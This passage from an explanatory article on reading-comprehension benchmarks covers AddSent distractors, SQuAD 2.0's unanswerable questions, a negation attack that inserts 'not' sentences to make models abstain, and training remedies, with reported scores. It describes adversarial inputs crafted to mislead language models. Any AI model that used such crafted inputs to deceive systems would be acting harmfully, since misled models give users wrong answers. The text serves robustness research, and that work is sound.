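A small calculation shows how word matching and similar vectors work together. One of Jia and Liang's questions is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raised money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The distractor is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

Suppose a model takes each content word of the question, finds the most similar word in a sentence, and adds up the similarities. The values below are invented, with 1 for an identical word:

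| Question word | Best match in the true sentence | Similarity | Best match in the distractor | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | Prague | 0.50 | city | 1.00 |
| Tesla | Tesla's | 1.00 | Tadakatsu | 0.60 |
| move | leave | 0.50 | moved | 0.95 |
| 1880 | 1880 | 1.00 | 1881 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | | **3.00** | | **3.45** |

The distractor wins even though it has the wrong person and the wrong year. If the score counted only words that match exactly apart from their endings, the sentences would tie at two each. Partial credit breaks the tie, because "Tadakatsu" and "1881" add 1.50 to the distractor's score, while "Prague" and "leave" add 1.00 to the true sentence's.

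Adding the similarities also lets good matches for "city" and "move" make up for the wrong name and date, whereas a person would require the name and date to match.

Real networks learn far more complicated scores, but FastQA's second extra number is a published form of soft matching. For each question word i, the network compares its vector with that of every passage word and uses softmax to divide one unit of credit among them. Passage word j then receives

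credit(j) = Σᵢ softmax(similarity of i to every passage word)ⱼ

If only identical words counted, a question word that occurred twice in the passage would give each occurrence 0.5 units of credit, and one that occurred once would give that occurrence the full unit. This favors rare words, which are often the important ones, but it can also favor a distractor. The original Tesla paragraph never uses the word "city", so the distractor's "city" could get most of the credit for that word.

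### Ranking without checking

A model can use softmax to turn the two totals into probabilities. With one candidate answer per sentence, "Chicago" gets 61% and "Prague", the correct answer, gets 39%. If the sentence about Prague is deleted and the best remaining competitor scores 0.50, "Chicago" rises to 95% because the correct answer is no longer among the candidates.

SQuAD 1.1 doesn't train a model to handle passages that lack the answer, because its passages always contain it. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a network that scored 86 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 scored only 66 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions.

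However, the guarantee that every passage contains an answer explains less about errors on AddSent than about errors on unanswerable questions. An AddSent passage still contains the correct answer, so a model could succeed by ranking the candidates better, without judging whether any of them is good enough. Learning to abstain might stop the model from answering "Chicago", but wouldn't by itself make it give the correct answer, "Prague".

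Giving models the option to abstain doesn't stop them from matching words either. Sen and Saffari trained BERT separately on five datasets, using a format that allows "no answer", and tested each model on all five. When a question shared more of its words with the passage, more models got it right if it was answerable, but fewer correctly abstained if it wasn't.

### Which questions survive a distractor

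The errors in Jia and Liang's experiments fit this account. 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the distractor itself rather than from elsewhere in the passage.

The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to answer correctly despite the distractor when the original passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. An exact match of this kind gives the sentence containing the correct answer a high score, so the model picks the distractor only if the distractor scores even higher.

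The ensemble failed more often on long questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but only 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang attribute this to how many words AddSent leaves unchanged. If it changes one content word out of three, the distractor keeps two-thirds of the question's content words and may look irrelevant, but if it changes one out of ten, the distractor keeps 90% and still closely resembles the question.

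These percentages are shares of the successes and failures, not success rates. They imply that the odds of surviving AddSent were about 2.7 times as high for questions with a four-word match as for those without, and about 3.6 times as high for short questions as for long ones. The figure for short questions may be somewhat inflated, because a short question has fewer words to change and Jia and Liang do not mention excluding questions whose paragraphs AddSent left unaltered.

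Which word the distractor changes also matters. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much each question word contributed to QANet's answer. In a question about what happened after Super Bowl XXIV, the word "Super" contributed little, and a distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the network. In a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" contributed a lot. A distractor about New Zealand did not mislead the network, but one that kept "Australia" did.

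In a test on 1,000 AddSent items that QANet had answered correctly without the distractor, the distractors misled it on 508. Distractors that lacked a noun or adjective that contributed strongly to the answer still misled it 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. QANet therefore does respond to some changes, mostly to words it already relies on.

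## SQuAD 2.0: questions whose only answer is a near miss

For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers write new questions that an unchanged passage seems to answer but doesn't. AddSent instead keeps the question and adds a misleading sentence to the passage.

One passage, from an article on the US Endangered Species Act, lists earlier conservation measures, including a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage never names the treaty, so a model should abstain, but one that matches words and answer types will return "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

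The passage has no true answer to rank first, so better ranking can't help here as it can with AddSent. The model has to determine whether its best candidate is good enough.

### Writing the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues set two rules for the unanswerable questions. Each question must be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a model could detect that it is unanswerable by counting the words the two share. The paragraph must also contain a plausible answer, meaning a span of the type the question asks for. If the question is which company someone founded in 1992, the paragraph has to mention a company. Without this rule, a model could abstain whenever it found no span of the right type.

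Earlier methods often broke these rules. One pairs a SQuAD question with a different paragraph from the same article. The new paragraph is often barely relevant, and sometimes it contains the answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore hired people to write the questions. Each worker received a whole article from SQuAD 1.1. For each paragraph, the worker saw the existing questions, wrote up to five new ones that the paragraph could not answer, and highlighted a plausible answer to each. The instructions showed how to adapt an existing question. For example, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" can be changed to ask what decentralization is "according to the local government". The paragraph mentions local government but doesn't give its view, and the UN programme's description becomes the plausible answer.

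The recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph, and the pay was $10.50 an hour. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because some workers had misunderstood the task and quit early. That left 53,775 unanswerable questions, which they combined with answerable ones from SQuAD 1.1:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 86,821 | 43,498 |
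| Development | 5,928 | 5,945 |
| Test | 4,530 | 4,332 |

The proportions differ because 157 of the 442 training articles have no unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed such articles from the development and test sets but kept them for training.

### Why the questions have no answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set by hand:

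| Type | Share | What the passage says | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies decided to outsource high-risk preparations. | What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced? |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread. | The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests? |
| Entity swap | 21% | The third assessment report projected a rise of 9–88 cm. | What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report? |
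| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels. | What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally? |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city until the war ended. | After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good? |
| Other neutral | 24% | Schuenemann and others concluded in 2011 that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. | Who discovered *Y. pestis*? |
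| Answerable | 7% | The passage does contain the answer. | – |

In the mutual exclusion example, the waiver came with a condition, so it can't also be unconditional. "Other neutral" covers the remaining cases in which the passage doesn't imply an answer.

The changes AddSent makes automatically are entity swaps (including numbers and dates) and antonyms. These account for 41 of the 100 questions, so a rule about names and antonyms could catch at most 41. In the *Y. pestis* example, the passage and the question mention the same bacterium but differ in the verb. The passage says Schuenemann "concluded" something about it, while the question asks who "discovered" it.

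Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted another 230 unanswerable questions, from 50 passages, into categories. About 21% were "entity salad", questions that combine names in nonsensical ways, so that no passage could answer them. One asks what implies that a problem is "NQ-complete", a garbled version of a real computer science term. Another 21% contained a false premise, and 16% asked for the opposite of something in the passage. Only 16% asked for a fact that the passage might reasonably have included but didn't, such as a record high temperature for January.

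In QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which the person asking can't see the text, missing facts accounted for 71% of the unanswerable questions. Asking without seeing the text is closer to how people use a search engine or an assistant. Yatskar notes that some SQuAD 2.0 questions are unlikely to occur to anyone who hasn't studied the passage.

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that every question type in the table except the answerable one has an invalid premise. The rainforest question does presuppose a decline that the passage contradicts. But the premise of the *Y. pestis* question is true, since someone did discover the bacterium and the name just isn't in the passage. A helpful system should correct a false premise, but when a fact is missing it can only report that the passage doesn't give it.

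### Scores in 2018

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three networks on SQuAD 2.0. The best was DocQA, a relative of BiDAF, combined with ELMo, pretrained word vectors that depend on context. It scored 66.3 F1 on the test set, which is closer to the 48.9 of a program that always abstains than to the 89.5 of people. Always abstaining scores 48.9 because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer.

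They also tested how much the crowdworkers' effort mattered by replacing the new questions with two kinds of automatic ones. The first kind pairs a question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen for its word overlap. The second uses AddSent's first step to alter the question and then stops. For example, it would ask "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" about the original passage on ABC. Each network trained on the same kind of question that it faced in the test. The development F1 scores were:

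| Network | SQuAD 2.0 | Question with another paragraph | Question altered by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with a no-answer option | 62.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| DocQA | 64.8 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 83.0 | 89.6 |

The best score on each automatic set was at least 15.4 points above the best on SQuAD 2.0. The questions altered by rule were the easiest, even though they contain the kinds of swap that had badly misled the 2017 models. A network trained on many such questions can learn to recognize them, perhaps by comparing names, or perhaps by learning which odd substitutions the rules tend to make. These scores don't show which.

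The plausible answers worked as intended. When the networks answered an unanswerable question in the development set, 49% to 55% of their answers exactly matched the span that the crowdworker had highlighted. Many others overlapped with it, and the average F1 between the networks' wrong answers and the highlighted spans was 63 to 70. People wrongly answered far fewer of these questions, but 46% of their wrong answers were also exact matches.

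### Passing the human score

Stanford keeps a public leaderboard of scores on the hidden test set. These entries mark the main steps:

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 63.37 | 66.25 |
| November 8, 2018 | BERT | 80.01 | 83.06 |
| March 20, 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble) | 87.15 | 89.47 |
| June 4, 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 90.94 | 93.21 |
| – | People | 86.83 | 89.45 |

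In March 2019, a system from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK became the first to beat the human score on both measures, less than ten months after the first entries. Its F1 was 0.02 points above the human score.

Rajpurkar and colleagues computed the human score by collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question from crowdworkers, whom they asked to spend about a minute on each, and taking the majority vote. A careful reader could score higher. A system that beats the human score therefore agrees with the dataset's labels more often than hurried people do.

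Large language models at first did poorly without training on the task. Sekharan and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT scored only 18.1 EM on SQuAD 2.0, with much of the loss coming from answers to unanswerable questions. In their own November 2026 paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7 EM without such training, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. They used 10,000 questions from the public development set, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the leaderboard's. The models differed greatly in how often they answered a question that the dataset labels unanswerable:

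| Model | Without SQuAD 2.0 training | After SQuAD 2.0 training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | – |

### Questions with the wrong label

Some of those answers may be right. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of their sample of "unanswerable" questions did have an answer in the passage, and Yatskar found 10.9%. Both samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

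A perfect reader would answer these questions and lose the point each time. Since 48.9% of the test questions carry the "unanswerable" label, the loss would be

0.07 × 48.9 ≈ 3.4 points, or 0.109 × 48.9 ≈ 5.3 points

The perfect reader's F1 would therefore be between about 94.7 and 96.6, even if it answered every answerable question exactly right. IE-Net's 93.2 is already close to that range, so small differences between the top systems are weak evidence of how well they read.

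Sekharan and colleagues used another language model, gpt-6-luna, to check the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to "unanswerable" questions. They gave it the passage, the question and the answer, but not the dataset's label. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers (90%) and 517 of Gemini's 564 (92%). If those decisions are right, at least 7.7% to 10.3% of the 5,010 questions labeled unanswerable can be answered, which is close to the two estimates made by hand. However, gpt-6-luna might accept a near miss for the same reason that the first model offered it. Sekharan and colleagues did not have people check its decisions.

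After training, Llama 3.3 70B answered only 5.4% of the questions labeled unanswerable, less than either manual estimate of the share that are actually answerable. It may have learned to recognize questions that crowdworkers meant to be unanswerable, and to decline them even when the passage answers them. The estimates are too rough to establish this, but SQuAD 2.0 does contain clues to the crowdworkers' intentions.

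### Clues in the wording

Writers often use a negative word to make a question unanswerable. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never". In four other datasets, the figures ranged from 14% to 37% for "n't" and from 6% to 48% for "never". A model can therefore do well on these SQuAD 2.0 questions by treating a negative word as a signal to abstain.

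This makes it hard to tell whether a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 understands negation. Sen and Saffari negated every test question, for example changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often BERT still gave the original answer. When trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, BERT almost never did, and its F1 against the original answers fell from 75.6 to 2.0. BERT models trained and tested on the other datasets kept between 48% and 94% of their original scores, which suggests that they mostly ignored the negation. The word "wasn't" alone could have produced the SQuAD 2.0 model's apparently better result, so a fairer test would include many negative questions that do have answers.

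Sen and Saffari also found that BERT still scored 49.5 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 with the question removed entirely. This is less alarming than it looks, because always abstaining scores 50.1 on the same development set, and they report that BERT's score came mainly from unanswerable items. The model had probably learned to abstain when nothing in the passage matched the question, which is sensible when there is no question.

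### Adding a sentence with "not"

A model could also decide whether to abstain by looking only at the sentence most similar to the question. This often works in SQuAD 2.0 because crowdworkers usually built each question around one sentence. If that sentence conflicts with the question, the model can abstain without checking the rest of the passage.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, designed an attack to expose this habit. It is meant to make a model abstain from a question that it can answer, rather than give a wrong answer as AddSent does. The attack puts "not" before the question's first adjective and replaces names and numbers in the correct answer with their nearest neighbors in GloVe. It then combines the altered question and answer into a statement and adds it to the passage.

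One question asks what choice is typically left independent in an effort to keep a discussion abstract. The answer in the passage is "encoding". The added sentence repeats the question's wording but says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent", which doesn't change the answer.

Tran and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a version of BERT pretrained to predict whole spans. All three had trained on SQuAD 2.0 and were free to abstain. The last two columns give shares of all the questions in the test:

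| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Correct answer became "no answer" | Correct answer became a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.8 | 24.2 | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 21.0 | 41.8% | 17.5% |
| SpanBERT | 87.3 | 28.6 | 37.9% | 22.8% |

The models' F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, mostly because they abstained on questions they had previously answered correctly. With ordinary AddSent-style distractors, they made that switch on only 15% to 21% of questions. The larger shift toward abstaining fits the suspicion that the models rely on one closely matching sentence and ignore the others.

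The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the word "not". The added sentence keeps all of the question's names and numbers, so it also resembles the question more closely than an AddSent distractor does. Tran and colleagues read 100 of the added sentences and found only 43 fluent. Another 49 made sense but were awkward, such as one about the "most not important type" of Norman art, and 8 were meaningless. The researchers give no human scores on the altered passages, though it is hard to imagine people losing anything like 57 points.

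### Other kinds of unanswerable question

Because every SQuAD 2.0 question is supposed to come with a plausible answer, models get little practice with questions that lack one, though such questions ought to be easier. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) tested this with simple "where" and "when" questions about single sentences, mostly drawn from a collection of texts with labeled events. In 250 cases, the sentence had no answer but did contain a time or place of the right type. For example, a reader can't tell where the loss occurred from "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election", but Mexico is a tempting answer. In another 246 cases, the sentence contained nothing of the right type, as when the question is "When was the arrest?" and the sentence is "He was arrested for his crimes".

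A large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 correctly abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in that dataset's development set. It abstained on 20.8% of the new questions that had a tempting answer and on only 28.5% of those that didn't. In the second group, it answered 176 of 246 questions even though the sentence contained no time or place of the kind required.

Sulem and colleagues then tried training BERT on MNLI before SQuAD 2.0. MNLI is a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, with labels for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They also tried a version with two labels, contradiction and everything else:

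| Training | SQuAD 2.0, all questions (F1) | New questions, tempting answer (% abstained) | New questions, no tempting answer (% abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 81.0 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| MNLI with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
| MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 82.6 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The three models score within two points of each other on SQuAD 2.0, but their abstention rates on the easier new questions range from 28.5% to 75.6%. The model with the highest SQuAD 2.0 score did much worse on the new questions than the model with the second-highest. A SQuAD 2.0 score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will abstain on other questions.

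Some of the drop may come from the change of format, since the new passages are single sentences and some of the questions are stilted, such as "Where is the loss?". But the same BERT model scored 62.4 F1 on 238 answerable questions of this kind, so it could still answer questions in this format and mainly failed to abstain when there was no answer.

Detectors built for large language models have a similar problem. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) compared a trained classifier with a method that measures answerability along one direction in a model's internal vectors. On datasets not used to train them, the classifier's performance fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction-based method's by 7.4%.

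## Training on distractors and on unanswerable questions

One remedy is to train a model on the near misses that mislead it. Some researchers add distractor sentences to the training passages but keep the right answer, so the model has to learn to choose between sentences. Others add unanswerable questions, which teach the model to reject its best candidate. Both approaches raise scores on near misses like those in the training data, but a model can get those scores by recognizing how the researchers built the examples, without comparing meanings.

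### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. Running all of AddSent on the full training set would have cost too much, so they used only its automatic steps and left out the crowdworkers' editing. They trained one network on the ordinary questions plus a version of each with a distractor, and another on the ordinary questions alone. The F1 scores were:

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
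|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

On AddSent, the retrained network came within five points of its ordinary score. AddSentMod puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, so a person's name becomes "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change should matter to a careful reader, but together they erased most of the gain from retraining.

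During training, the distractor was always the last sentence and always contained one of a few fixed fake answers. Jia and Liang suggest that the network learned to ignore last sentences and to reject those answers. Both strategies work on AddSent without requiring the network to compare the names and dates in a sentence with those in the question.

### Varying the position and the fake answers

Wang and Bansal removed both clues with a procedure called AddSentDiverse. It inserts each distractor at a random point in the paragraph. It takes the fake answer from another SQuAD training question whose answer has the same type, so a place name can become any of thousands of others instead of always "Chicago". Because each fake answer is also the right answer to some other question, a model that learned to always reject it would get that other question wrong.

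They tested this on an improved BiDAF network that also used ELMo's word vectors, and made distractor examples 20% of the training data. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | No distractor | AddSent (at the end) | Moved to the start | Moved to a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
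| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Training on AddSentDiverse raised the AddSentMod score from 46.85 to 77.06. The resulting model did slightly worse on AddSent than one trained on AddSent, so a researcher who tested only on AddSent would have chosen the less robust model.

The position of the distractor was a much stronger clue than the fake answer. When Wang and Bansal always put training distractors at the end, the network scored 79.54 on distractors at the end but 51.96 on distractors at the start. With training distractors always at the start, it scored 79.81 at the start and 60.22 at the end. When distractors were placed randomly but used AddSent's fixed fake answers, the network scored 73.65 on AddSentMod, only 3.4 points below its score with varied fake answers.

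They also predicted the effects of other placements. A network that reads a paragraph in both directions can learn how far distractors tend to be from either end. SQuAD paragraphs typically have about three to seven sentences, so a distractor that is always the sixth sentence will often be near the end. Training on such distractors should therefore help more with distractors at the end than at the start, and the model did score higher at the end (77.73 F1) than at the start (64.42). Making the distractor the third sentence gave more even scores of 75.47 at the end and 72.79 at the start.

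However, all of these tests use AddSent's rules for changing the question. They show that the network no longer depends on position or on particular fake answers, but not that it would detect a kind of change it wasn't trained on, such as a different verb.

### Synonym and antonym marks

The same network can also receive marks on words that have a synonym or antonym in the other text, which did little for it after ordinary training. Wang and Bansal tried the marks again with AddSentDiverse:

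| Training | Marks | No distractor | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| SQuAD only | Yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | No | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

They conclude that the marks help only when the training data includes distractors. A mark can show that a sentence has "foreign" where the question has "domestic", but the network still has to learn that this mismatch counts against the sentence. When the training data includes distractors, the sentence with the antonym often contains the wrong answer, so training pushes the network to lower that sentence's score.

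The results support this only in part. The marks added about two points on AddSent with either kind of training, though this gain removed a larger share of the remaining errors after training on AddSentDiverse (8.5%, against 3.7%). The difference is clearer on ordinary questions, where training on distractors lowered the network's score by 1.16 points without the marks but only 0.13 with them. Spotting antonyms may let the network reject distractors without also rejecting good sentences that resemble the question.

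After both improvements, only a third of the remaining AddSent errors (46) were answers taken from the distractor. Another 88 were on questions that the network also got wrong without a distractor. Most of the 46 involved changed names, which the marks do not address, or badly formed distractors that did answer the question.

### Small changes to word vectors

"Adversarial training" can also refer to a method from image recognition that adds no sentences. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, applied it to BERT by slightly changing the vectors of the input words. For each training item, they compute the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the vectors x increases the model's error fastest. They then move the vectors a short distance in that direction:

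x′ = x + ε‖x‖ · g/‖g‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. For SQuAD, ε is 0.01, so the change is 1% of that length. BERT trains on both x and x′, with the same correct answer for each.

Their best version also used a variant that needs no correct answers, because it only trains the model to give the same output before and after the change. Together, the two methods raised a large BERT model from 91.4 to 92.4 F1 on ordinary questions, from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent. These gains closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary questions, but only about 6% on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement on distractors to better general performance.

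This is expected, because the method trains a model to keep its answer when the vectors change slightly, which protects against oversensitivity. Distractors exploit overstability instead.

The method helped most on items with many rare words. On SQuAD 2.0 items where fewer than 1% of the words were rare, it raised BERT's F1 by 0.9 points, from 85.4 to 86.3. Where more than 5% were rare, it raised F1 by 2.2 points, from 82.4 to 84.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that the changes improve the vectors of words that BERT rarely sees in training.

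### Training on SQuAD 2.0

Unanswerable questions resemble their passages but differ in some detail, so training on them might also help a model resist distractors. Tran and colleagues tested this by training BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. They then added automatically generated distractors to the passages of answerable questions. For example, for a question about the name of the water body to the east, the answer is the Colorado River and the distractor is "Sea is the name of the water body that is found to the west."

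The last column gives F1 when the model had to return a span:

| Model | Training data | No distractor | With distractor | With distractor, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
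| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

When a distractor was added, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored well below the version trained on SQuAD 1.1, but it was less likely to give a wrong answer. Its score fell from 84.8 to 58.0. The distractor changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 8.0% of questions, compared with 24.5% for the SQuAD 1.1 version. On another 20.5%, the SQuAD 2.0 version abstained after answering correctly without the distractor.

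RoBERTa's second choice was often the right answer on these 1,212 questions, with an average F1 of 44.7. Without the option to abstain, its score rose 17 points to 75.1, 4.6 points above the SQuAD 1.1 version. About 9 of those points came from these questions (20.5% of 44.7), and the rest came from questions it had not answered correctly even without a distractor.

This suggests that training on SQuAD 2.0 helps RoBERTa reject the distractor, but that the model then often labels the question unanswerable instead of picking an answer from the right sentence. Removing the option to abstain solves this only when the user knows that the passage contains an answer. With a search engine, there is usually no guarantee that the retrieved passage contains one.

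The advantage mostly carried over to five other question answering datasets. When forced to answer, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 averaged 42.3 F1 with distractors, against 39.3 for those trained on SQuAD 1.1, though they were slightly worse without distractors (53.7 against 54.5). With distractors, they did better on every dataset except HotpotQA, where SpanBERT's F1 fell from 46.4 to 32.3 while BERT and RoBERTa improved.

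### Passages with two right answers

Tran and Kretchmar, two members of the same team, tried to get this benefit without forcing the model to answer. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024), they changed both how a model abstains and what its training passages contain.

BERT normally abstains by choosing a special position outside the passage. Tran and Kretchmar instead have the model abstain when the best span's combined start and end score is below zero. Softmax alone can't support this rule because it depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. They therefore add a second loss, computed separately for each word, which uses the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to turn a score s into the probability that an answer starts or ends at that word, so that a score of zero always means a probability of 0.5.

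For an unanswerable question, every word should end up with a negative score. The second loss pushes a word's score s down with a gradient of size σ(s), which is at least 0.5 when s is zero or higher. The ordinary loss has twice the weight and a target probability of 1/n for each of the n words, so it can push a score up with a gradient of at most 2/n, or about 0.005 for inputs of 384 tokens. Training therefore always lowers a score that is zero or higher.

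Tran and Kretchmar also gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second right answer. To find one, they paired each question with ten other passages and took the answer that ten trained models gave most often, if it differed from the original answer. They had GPT-3.5 turn the question and new answer into a statement, then inserted it at a random place in the original passage. For a question about which resolution made genocide a prosecutable act in 1948, they added a sentence stating that "Resolution 46/3" did. The statement is historically false but answers the question, and they counted both answers as correct in training.

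The table gives average F1 for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT after training on SQuAD 2.0. The negation attack is the one that adds a sentence with "not" to make a model abstain:

| Training | Answerable questions | With AddOneSent distractors | With negation attack | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 | 76.1 |
| New loss | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 79.7 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 81.1 |

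With both changes, the average drop in score under the two attacks shrank from 40.7 points to 13.2. The second answers were responsible for this improvement, because the word-by-word loss alone left the drop at 41.3 points. Second answers also helped models trained on SQuAD 1.1, which cannot abstain. Adding them without the word-by-word loss raised these models' AddOneSent score from 66.7 to 73.8 and lowered their score on ordinary questions by only 0.2 points.

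The new loss helped with a different problem. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 often fail to abstain when a question was not written to resemble the passage. On a set of such questions, the new loss raised the average score from 47.3 to 61.7.

Training with second answers helps, which is surprising because the model learns to accept the added sentence and sees no new distractors. Tran and Kretchmar argue that a model trained on ordinary datasets takes a shortcut by relying on each question having at most one answer. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 might, for example, learn to abstain when two sentences seem to give conflicting answers. With two right answers, the training loss is lowest if the model splits its probability equally between them, so it has to recognize each one even when the other is present. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it directly.

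The improvement came with a 4.9-point drop in F1 on answerable questions without a distractor. The score on unanswerable questions rose by 5.0 points. Together, these changes suggest that the models abstain more often.

Training on false statements could also encourage models to pick unsupported answers. To check this, Tran and Kretchmar replaced the added sentence with the second answer alone, so the passage contained the words "Resolution 46/3" but no claim about them. RoBERTa's F1 fell only slightly, from 78.8 without the words to 78.4 with them. However, a bare phrase is much easier to reject than a near-miss sentence.

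### Unanswerable questions from word swaps

*A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) automatically generates extra unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0 by changing one word or name in an answerable question.

The antonym method replaces a noun, adjective or verb in the question with its opposite in WordNet. For example, it changes "native" to "foreign" in "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?" If there are several possible versions, it keeps the one to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the highest probability, which filters out some awkward wording.

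Their entity method replaces a name in the question with another of the same type from the passage. For example, "How old was Beyoncé when she met LaTavia Roberson?" becomes "How old was Beyoncé when she met Kelly Rowland?" The passage mentions Kelly Rowland, so a model can't reject the question just by checking whether the name appears there. AddSent would instead use a similar name from outside the passage.

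They added 34,180 antonym questions or 47,624 entity questions to the SQuAD 2.0 training set. The F1 scores on the development set were:

| Model | No added questions | Antonym swaps | Entity swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| BERT-large | 81.2 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| ALBERT-large | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.6 |

Entity swaps helped BERT-large more than questions from a 593-million-parameter rewriting system, which raised its score only to 82.0. Stronger models gained little or nothing. Combining both kinds of swap was no better than using entity swaps alone.

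Yang and colleagues had found a similar gain with far fewer questions. They added 4,000 entity swaps and 4,000 questions paired with a different paragraph from the same article, which raised BERT-large's score from 81.9 to 84.4. Adding more of these questions did not improve it significantly.

Automatic swaps sometimes leave a question answerable. For example, the antonym method produced "Chopin's mother married who?" for a passage that answers it by saying whom Chopin's father married. Annotators judged 78% of the swapped questions in a sample to be unanswerable, compared with 83% of the crowdworkers' questions. Mislabeled questions may teach a model to abstain when it should answer. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, all the automatic methods lowered scores on answerable questions, though 5,000 entity swaps did so only slightly.

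They did not test their models on passages with distractors. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that swapped questions would help a model reject a distractor, but that it might then abstain instead of finding the right answer.

### Comparing names of the same type

A distractor usually offers a name or date of the right type. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh designed a loss that trains a model to separate the right answer from others of its type. When the answer is an entity, such as a person or date, the program spaCy finds up to five other entities of the same type in the passage. If S is the sum of a span's start and end scores, the loss for each question is

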